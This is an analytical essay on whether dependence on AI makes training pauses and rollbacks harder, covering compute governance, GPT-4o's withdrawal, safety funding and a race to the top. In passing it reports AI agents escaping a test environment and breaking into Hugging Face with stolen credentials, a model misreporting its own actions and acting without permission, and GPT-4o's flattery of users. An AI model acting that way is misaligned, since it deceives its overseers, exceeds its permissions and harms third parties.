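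Inaction also has a more mundane explanation, which is a lack of legal authority. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of harmful AI systems, examined 632 cases in which somebody could have stopped a system but nobody did. In 506 of them, or 80 percent, the missing element was the legal authority to act. That suggests that legislators could remove much of the obstacle by granting the authority in advance, though it doesn't show that officials would use it against a system on which millions of people relied. For physical harms and for systems that act on their own, the missing element was more often the technical means of stopping the system.

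### Fast takeoff leaves less to undo and less time

In a fast takeoff, people would have little time to become dependent on AI. Christiano thought that faster improvement made wide deployment less likely, so the same problems would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. In that case, stopping the lab's project would barely affect institutions such as hospitals.

If AI progressed quickly, it would be hard to stop in time. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year. If a legislature then took two years to pass a law, the law would be out of date by twenty years of progress at today's pace. For this reason, Christiano thought fast progress was more dangerous, even though people would depend on AI less.

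A gradual takeoff may not allow much more time, since Zvi notes that "gradual" can mean only a handful of years. A hospital could stop hiring clerks in that time, but rival governments may not be able to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections.

### Whether the mechanisms are too vague

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave their social mechanisms vague, mainly targeting Kulveit and colleagues and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that they treat technology as if it followed its own logic and society as passive. In their scenarios, every feedback makes the danger worse. But people would probably fight back, as they have before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win protection from AI.

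*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) partly answers the objection that the argument is vague. It turns the central loop in Kulveit and colleagues' account into a formal model, in which an AI adviser's influence today affects how much influence it will have later. Economists have long used similar models to study habits and the cost of switching suppliers. But a precise model of a mechanism does not by itself show that the mechanism is strong, and advice to an individual differs greatly from a government's decision about a halt. It is easier to check the mechanisms of entrenchment directly, for example by counting the trained clerks a hospital still employs or timing how long it can run with its AI switched off.

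The charge of one-sidedness is harder to answer. Resistance could slow adoption and build political support for a halt. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI would be especially useful allies, because for some years they would still know how to do the work. Jedlička concedes, however, that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. A slow adopter could halt with less economic disruption and might preserve skills that others had lost, although it would still have to worry about its rivals. Dependence is therefore likely to be less uniform than the gradual scenarios imply.

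### The weakest premise

The argument's weakest premise is that serious warnings come late. Developers can test a model before they release it, when no customer depends on it yet. OpenAI's decision to pause its own staff's use of a new model shows that problems can appear at that stage. The most powerful system may also be one that its developer hasn't released, which weakens the link that *Takeover Not Required* draws between a system's power and its use.

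Some dangers give earlier warning than others. A laboratory test may reveal that a model can help someone make a virus, but it is unlikely to reveal what happens when thousands of organizations rely on the same model and it fails everywhere at once, because that danger exists only after wide adoption. Christiano argues that warnings may also come late because people who are good at correcting small failures may never see a medium-sized one, so the first failure alarming enough to make them act could be very large.

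Defenders of the argument could adopt a weaker premise, that early warnings will come but will be too ambiguous to persuade anyone. This is more plausible, but the argument would then depend more on its claim about how decision-makers weigh uncertain harm, and the history of earlier technologies is a better guide to that than any scenario.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion holds more clearly for a rollback than for a training pause, because a training pause would leave the hospital's model running.

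## The reply that training can stop while deployed AI keeps running

People who make the separation reply can accept that society will come to depend heavily on AI, but they deny that this makes a training pause disruptive, because a pause takes away nothing already in use. The hospital would lose only improvements it might have bought later, which it has never relied on. An organization satisfied with its current model also has little reason to fight a pause in building the next one.

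In two recent halts, customers kept access to existing models. Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next Claude model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment, while its existing models stayed available, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. OpenAI canceled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which sometimes misreported its own actions and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, as Pearl (2026) described in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. But both halts were short and voluntary, so they are weak evidence about a pause that governments imposed on all developers for years.

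### How Barnett's regime would work

To enforce a long pause, governments would have to stop large training runs without stopping inference. Barnett describes a regime for doing this:

1. Governments ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. Small runs, and runs aimed at narrow and safe tasks, can continue.
2. Owners move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor.
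3. Monitoring equipment checks that nobody is using the chips for banned training or tampering with them.
4. Governments track the production of new chips, so that these go only to monitored data centers.
5. Governments restrict research that would make the ceiling on training ineffective.
6. Each country applies these rules at home and lets other countries verify that it does.

Hospitals and other users could keep running existing models throughout the pause. Barnett favors this because it makes restraint less economically damaging and politically easier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button" for training above a threshold, but concedes that some of the necessary hardware isn't ready.

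The limits on research are there because training keeps getting more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose governments set the ceiling at one-hundredth of what a dangerous model would need today. Someone could train that model under the ceiling after a little over four years at the slowest of these rates, or after just over one year at the fastest. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling until it covered clusters too small to find.

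Some proposals would limit inference as well. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model. A service that needed more than that to run would have to shrink, so this kind of limit could affect users from the first day.

### Where the separation breaks down

Barnett would allow inference only on models that are not catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another model that would, or be modified to do either. Once a developer has trained such a model, even without releasing it, governments have to monitor inference as well as training. They could look for forbidden uses, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models.

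However, copies of a model are easy to hide. The weights of the leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many chips. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could report unusually heavy inference, but notes that this is more intrusive than checking for large training runs, because somebody has to learn what customers are using the chips for. A hospital that sends patient records to its model might well object to this monitoring.

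Inference can also speed up AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how developers divide their computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. A developer forbidden to start a large training run could use its spare chips to run thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers. If the copies found more efficient training methods, the ceiling would have to fall faster. Barnett adds that limits on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

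Anthropic has begun to limit this use of its own models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. A government could in principle impose a longer ban of the same kind and let the hospital keep using its AI. But inspectors would struggle to distinguish AI research from the hospital's use, because much AI research is ordinary software engineering. Rewriting a developer's training program, for example, is similar work to rewriting a hospital's scheduling program.

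A training pause would hurt shareholders, who are paying partly for models that don't exist yet. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion on November 19, in the largest stock market debut on record, and announced the delay in training its latest model eleven days later. Users might feel the effects later if a developer short of money raised its prices or closed a service.

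Rivalry also makes developers reluctant to pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. While announcing the delay, Amodei described a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Ortutay reports that his reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. None of these reasons depends on whether existing services would keep running.

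Distrust between governments could weaken the case for separating training from deployment more than the problems already described. If one country suspected that another had found a way to fool the monitoring equipment, it might demand to see everything the other's chips were doing. Barnett writes that, as a last resort, countries might power off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. A hospital that relied on those chips would then lose its model even though nobody thought the model was dangerous, and a pause meant for training would have become a rollback of deployed AI. Barnett and colleagues list hardware that can run models but can't train them efficiently as a possible remedy. It would help only after data centers had replaced their current chips with it.

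During a long pause, the hospital's model would also become outdated. Its training data would contain nothing about drugs approved after it was trained, and attackers would keep looking for ways around its safeguards. Staff could supply some of the missing information with each request, and developers could make some repairs with the small training runs that Barnett permits. But further training can also make a model more capable, so regulators would have to distinguish runs that repair a model from those that improve its capabilities.

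Nobody knows how quickly a frozen model would lose its usefulness, because developers usually replace models first. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and, according to its published schedule, plans to withdraw it from its service for software developers in December 2026, sixteen months later. During a pause of several years, developers would have to maintain models for much longer than they do now. But their customers already cope with having to change models every year or two, which suggests that many of them care less about which model they use than about having one.

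### Going back to an older model

If only the newest model is dangerous, a developer can return customers to an earlier one. This is a mild form of rollback because AI still does the work, and it can cause very little disruption. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to its model GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, found that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, and began restoring an earlier version three days later. Few people could have built anything on the new version in that time.

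Going back to an older model gets harder as customers come to use what only the newer one can do. A hospital could probably switch back without much trouble after a month, but after two years it might be using the new model to check prescriptions because it was the first version accurate enough to do so. The hospital would then have to find pharmacists to do that work. Going back would also be pointless if the older model had the same dangerous ability.

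The older model must also still be running. Developers rarely delete a retired model, as Caswell (2026) explains in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, so they can usually bring it back. But customers can't use a model that is only in storage. According to guidance on Microsoft's support site, once the company's cloud service retires a model, every request to that model returns an error, and software tied to that version breaks.

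To avoid such failures, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. Customers might therefore not get this notice if a model is dangerous. They would cope best if the developer kept the previous model in service for some time after releasing each new one, though that takes chips the developer could use for something else.

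### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, shows how users react when a developer takes away a model they like. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's standard model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older model without a transition period. ChatGPT then had 700 million weekly users. Willison (2025) records in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that Altman promised the next day to restore the model for some paying customers. By August 12, all paying customers had it back, along with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

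OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o partly to spare users from choosing among a confusing list of models, not as a safety measure. Still, it had said only days earlier that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It then restored the model within days because some customers complained, despite this known safety weakness. That supports the entrenchment argument, although the danger was mild compared with that of a model that could help someone make a virus.

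The complaints had less to do with work than the hospital example might suggest. Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were also more likely to mention users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are little evidence of how anyone but the most vocal users felt. Businesses whose own software used GPT-4o had less reason to protest, because OpenAI had left the model available to them.

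On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time on February 13, and it did not reverse this withdrawal. It explained that since the first withdrawal it had given its newer models a warmer style and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure was low partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and university customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customized chatbots until April 3.

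Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the campaign between August 2025 and March 2026. Supporters were still active in October 2026, and one proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would rule out any later rollback. OpenAI did not bring GPT-4o back to ChatGPT, and it plans to end software developers' access to the remaining versions on January 14, 2027.

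OpenAI succeeded the second time after six months, by which time most people had moved to something they liked at least as well. That is encouraging for planned retirements. But in both cases users got a newer model in exchange, whereas in a safety rollback they would usually get an older one or none.

### The costs of each kind of halt

The table divides rollback in two, because returning to an older model costs so much less than withdrawing AI altogether.

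| Halt | Cost to users | Cost to developers and investors | What makes it more expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Lost improvements, and models that slowly go out of date | Ground lost to rivals, and data centers built for models that never arrive | Governments that distrust monitoring and switch off chips |
| Release freeze | The new model's improvements and repairs | Money spent on training that sales can't recover | Serious flaws in the old model that the new one would have fixed |
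| Rollback to an older model | Abilities the older model lacks, and time spent adapting software | Angry customers, and the expense of keeping old models ready | New work that only the newer model can do, or an older model no longer in service |
| Rollback with no replacement | The service itself, and in critical work possibly lives | Lost revenue and reputation | The loss of trained staff and older systems |

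## The reply that dependence pays for safety work

The funding reply goes further than the separation reply and treats dependence as mostly good, because the hospital's fees for its model help pay the people who look for dangers in it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives the main recent statement of this reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He describes a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly, in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially.

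The reply combines four claims:

- Revenue pays for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.
- Capable models in wide use give safety researchers something real to study.
- Customers, insurers and regulators demand reliability from the systems they depend on.
- A cautious developer that succeeds commercially pulls its rivals toward better practices.

### Revenue and the share spent on safety

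Revenue has increased how much developers can spend on safety. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research computing in one week of July. If half of the quarter's computing went to research, and 6 percent of that to safety, the safety work cost about $300 million, more than two-thirds of Anthropic's total computing bill for 2023.

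But the same money pays for more capable models. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, 5 percent of it on safety. Its revenue then triples, and so does its research budget.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Capability research | $9.5 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Capability spending per dollar of safety spending | $19 | $19 |

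Whether this helps depends on which work finishes first. Suppose a dangerous model takes $57 billion of capability research to build and $4 billion of safety research to make safe. On the original budget, the developer builds the model after six years and finishes the safety work after eight. On the tripled budget, the developer builds the model after two years and finishes the safety work eight months later. In both cases, only three-quarters of the safety work is done when the model is built. Growth also leaves less time for work that more money can't speed up, such as passing a law or watching how a model behaves over a year of use.

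A defender of the funding reply could answer that rivals would do the capability research anyway, so a cautious developer adds safety work without bringing the danger much closer. Whether this is true depends on how much the developer speeds up the whole field.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a lab that gives 50 percent of its computing to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Gan assumes that safety knowledge depends on safety's share of the computing rather than the amount, so the lab can become safer by reallocating chips but not by growth alone. In a scenario where catastrophe is 75 percent likely at full speed, the lab can cut that to 51 percent by taking chips from customers, who would lose about two months' average service. These probabilities come from assumed risks, so they illustrate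 the trade-off and aren't forecasts.

The funding reply also leaves out a drawback of dependence. In the model, customers use chips as well as pay for them. Anthropic told investors that demand for its computing has historically exceeded supply, so a chip that answers the hospital's requests isn't available to a safety researcher. Still, capability research competes with safety work for chips more than customers do. Gan finds that in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on computing went to something other than paying customers. With a split like that, slowing capability research is the cheaper way to fund more safety work in the model.

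That would still let a company earn revenue. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) illustrate this with a company that cuts capability research from 66 percent of its computing to 20 percent, while using 51 percent to serve customers. The need to fund safety work is therefore a reason to keep selling AI, but not necessarily to spend the proceeds on more capable models. A company that did this alone might lose its customers to a rival with a better model, so the plan works best if its rivals slow down too.

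Other measures of safety's share are rough, but they also suggest that it is small:

- Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.
- *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the labs' publications by title, and found safety's share falling at Anthropic. Titles are a poor guide to spending, however.
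- A group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent of research computing is less than a fifth of that.

Philanthropy adds little by comparison. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna have given roughly $336 million to AI safety since 2011. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, puts all safety spending worldwide at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, against more than $100 billion for capabilities. That estimate is probably out of date, since Anthropic's safety computing alone, at $300 million a quarter, would come to $1.2 billion a year.

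AI revenue may soon increase these donations, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, according to *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*. Larger donations would support the reply that dependence pays for safety work, but their size would depend on Anthropic's share price, and the recipients might need to criticize Anthropic.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. This was the best-known attempt to set safety's share of resources in advance. Less than a year later, in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that was supposed to do the work, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as The Next Web reported.

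Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, the pledged amount would have become a smaller share of its computing over time, because the pledge covered a share of only the computing it had secured by 2023. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, 20 percent of one year's spending is less than 1 percent of the spending three years later.

OpenAI has since broken up other groups doing related work. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. In early 2026 it moved the seven members of its mission alignment team to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the company denied disbanding it (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*,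 2026). Staff may well continue the same work in a new team, but once a team with a stated budget is gone, outsiders can no longer check whether the work gets the resources the company promised.

### What researchers learn from capable models

In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own and weren't capable of serious deception. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

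He is probably right that alignment researchers can learn more now. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Researchers could not have learned how such a group behaves from any model available in 2023.

But that incident happened during a test with no customers involved, so it shows that researchers need capable models, not that the public needs to depend on them. Wide use does reveal some flaws that tests miss, such as GPT-4o's poor handling of emotionally dependent users. TechBriefly (2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, has said deployment speeds up feedback and learning. In an economic model by Joshua Gans, faster adoption is generally better for a similar reason. Even so, a trial in ten hospitals might reveal most of the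 problems that could arise in a thousand, and would leave far fewer hospitals unable to work without AI.

Amodei's argument about 2023 also covers only one use of the time a halt would have provided. He writes that slowing down now would allow public deliberation about AI. Governments could have started that deliberation in 2023, along with work on inspections and treaties, and a halt then would have disrupted fewer people.

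Amodei's argument also implies that a pause becomes worthwhile only once models are capable enough to learn from, and by then many organizations rely on them. The period in which a pause would be useful may be short. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet, which is less time than the extra year or two he hopes to gain.

Developers also decide who may study their models and what the public hears. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave internal data to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and let it interview staff. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. The precaution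 is sensible, but it keeps much of what researchers learn from frontier models inside the company that sells them.

### The safety work that customers pay for

Customers will pay for some kinds of safety work and have no reason to pay for others.

| Safety work | Who wants it | Effect on the developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model more accurate and dependable | Customers and their insurers | Raises it |
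| Making a model refuse to help with crime or weapons | Regulators, the public and customers who fear a scandal | Mostly protects it, though needless refusals annoy customers |
| Monitoring the developer's own AI agents | The developer, and anyone the agents might attack | Adds costs now and may prevent larger ones |
| Gathering evidence that a profitable model should be withdrawn | People the model might harm, many of whom aren't customers | Lowers it |

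The hospital wants correct prescriptions, and its insurer wants fewer claims for wrong ones, but neither has much reason to pay for research into how the model could harm strangers, for example by helping someone make a virus. The developer's own insurer might have a reason, but no insurer could cover the cost of a pandemic. Customers can even work against safety, as they did when their complaints led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o despite its known weakness.

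Regulators can demand protection for people who aren't customers. But strict regulation in a company's home region doesn't guarantee that the company will be careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked the French developer Mistral last, although the European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation.

The Hugging Face breach shows how commercial pressure can affect monitoring. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 Democratic members of Congress, which cites the New York Times. When OpenAI later replayed the incident, its new monitoring software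 flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

After the breach, OpenAI spent heavily on safety work that customers hadn't asked for. It stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and paused its largest planned training run. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it wouldn't pass this on to customers. A company with less revenue might have struggled to afford this. But OpenAI had the money before the breach too, and it spent more on safety because its executives had seen the damage.

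### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It insists that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. Later reports said OpenAI had checked the employees' phones and found that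 their chats with an outside safety researcher were set to delete messages automatically.

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, explains that she had been given access for recruiting, had already asked for that access to be removed, and reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also deny leaking to the press and worry that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

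Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's commercial success didn't protect them. If OpenAI is right, it enforced the kind of confidentiality rule that most companies have, and the case is little evidence of how committed it is to safety. The researchers rank OpenAI's summer work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements there, so the company had recently supported work that could embarrass it.

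Under either account, people who study a company's models from the inside can suddenly lose their access. The more a model earns, the more sensitive any evidence against it becomes, and the more reason the company has to control who sees that evidence. Independent evaluators avoid part of this problem. METR, for example, runs on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, but it still needs their permission to study their models from the inside.

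### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses "race to the top" to describe how a successful, cautious company can improve its rivals. He explains that other companies can copy published safety methods, and that competition for staff spreads good practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

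In one promising example, Amodei committed Anthropic on September 12, 2026, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar public commitment the same day, according to Korbak and colleagues. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face breach and had already brought in METR to investigate it, so Anthropic's example may not have been the cause. *Two Anthropics* raises the same doubt about the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which resemble Anthropic's. Large labs facing similar regulatory pressure might have written similar policies anyway, which makes the claim of a race to the top hard to disprove.

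The pull is also uneven. In the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI now leads on risk assessment and Meta has climbed from sixth place to fourth, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Three companies received failing grades. On military use, the cautious companies moved toward the others. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

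Amodei concedes that a leading company does more to raise its rivals' safety standards but also accelerates the field. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They write that METR attributed much of the gain to help from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate.

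Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's filing to go public showed it would not slow down alone. About a month later, Anthropic delayed its next main training run without waiting for anyone else, though only for about six weeks. The same filing showed commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing, which would make a long delay much harder to afford.

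Amodei also says that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. A cautious developer could then stay slightly behind its rivals and still influence them, while doing less to speed them up. But it would probably earn less and so have less money for the safety research its revenue is supposed to fund.

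## The view that pausing costs more because AI is worth more

The value view holds that a pause costs more as AI services become worth more to the customers who buy them. Its supporters regard the rising cost as accurate information about how much AI helps people, and they think governments should take it into account. The funding reply instead values AI revenue because it can pay for safety work.

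A pause could delay very large benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. About 60 million people die each year. If, for illustration, a one-year pause delayed cures that would have saved a tenth of them, 6 million people would die because of the pause. Few people would blame it, because the patients would die of familiar diseases. Officials who consider only visible harms might therefore be too willing to pause, whereas the entrenchment argument implies that they will be too reluctant.

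Large benefits don't settle whether to pause, however, and Amodei himself wants developers to slow down. *AI pause can be the best course of action* accepts that people would die preventable deaths during a five-year pause, but argues that pausing could be right even if the risk of disaster were only 5 percent. With about 8 billion people alive, a pause that led to 6 million deaths would, on average, save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

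### The comparison with electricity

Some opponents of a pause compare it to pausing electricity in 1880. So many later inventions needed electricity that a pause would have held back most other technologies too. These opponents expect AI to drive most economic growth in the same way. If they are right, supporters of a pause can't plausibly say they favor technology in general and are making a single exception.

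*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains how AI could have such a large effect. An economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI could do workers' jobs, firms could spend their profits on more AI, which would earn more profits to reinvest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, in a simple model, an economy that invested at least 20 percent of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. They think such growth is about as likely as not by the end of the century, but warn against high confidence in that estimate.

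The comparison shows that a pause can be very costly even before people depend on the technology. Hardly anyone had electric power in 1880, so a pause then would have interrupted almost no services, but the world would have lost later inventions. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a training pause would be expensive, but it doesn't show that dependence makes one more expensive. It also leaves out the main reason for pausing AI, since nobody in 1880 had good reason to fear that electricity would wipe out humanity.

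A training pause might also reduce growth less than the comparison suggests, because firms could keep finding new uses for existing models, for example in robots. But if governments enforced the pause by restricting the supply of chips, they would slow robotics too, because developers train robots partly in simulations that need a lot of computing power.

### How much of the cost reflects AI's value

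A halt can become more harmful because AI has become more valuable, or because people have become less able to manage without it. In MIRI's essay, a hospital goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200 after it adopts AI. If the hospital had since lost its clerks and its old software, and could save only 60 lives a week without AI, withdrawing AI would mean 140 fewer lives saved each week. The benefit of AI accounts for 100 of these, and the hospital's lost fallback capacity accounts for the other 40.

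Managers deciding whether to withdraw the AI today should count all 140 deaths, because the patients would die whatever the reason. The value view is right about that, but the full 140 is not a measure of how much good AI does, and the 40 were avoidable. Managers therefore have a reason to keep trained staff while they still can, which would make a later halt less harmful without giving up any of AI's benefits.

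### Whether AI development could restart

A pause would do much more harm if it became permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that it probably would. According to the essay, AI progress depends on long-run improvements in computer chips and on growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of scarce funding. Progress would then be only as fast as improvements in chips allowed. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

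Others fear that politics would make a pause permanent. They point to the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that people pass on to their children, which governments may never lift.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk of stopping AI for an extremely long time. She compares people with this worry to a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters believe. Human cloning is different because few people ever had a practical use for it, while many organizations already use AI every day.

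Grace's reply exposes a tension in the value view, because the more valuable AI is, the more a pause costs and the more reason investors have to return when it ends. The fear of an AI winter makes most sense if AI's largest benefits are distant and it earns too little in the meantime to keep investors interested. In that case, a pause would also cost less in the short run.

Some plans for a pause include a way to restart:

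- Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops capability research and moves its staff to alignment and product work. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training. The company would keep its experts and its revenue, though investors who had paid for more capable models might still leave.
- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race on regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

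Investment may also fall without any pause. *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (Krugman, 2026) predicts that companies will postpone or cancel many of their announced projects because lenders are losing confidence and the public is hostile. If he is right, governments can't keep investment from falling just by refusing to pause. Krugman also doubts that AI companies will earn enough to justify their spending, so the size of the boom is poor evidence of how much AI is worth.

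### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a different case against drastic measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a technology like electricity or the internet that can transform society without becoming anything like a separate, superintelligent species. In their account, researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people gradually adopt the products. Narayanan's slides on the paper give the example of language models, which companies turned into tools for writing software. People without training then used those tools to make simple apps.

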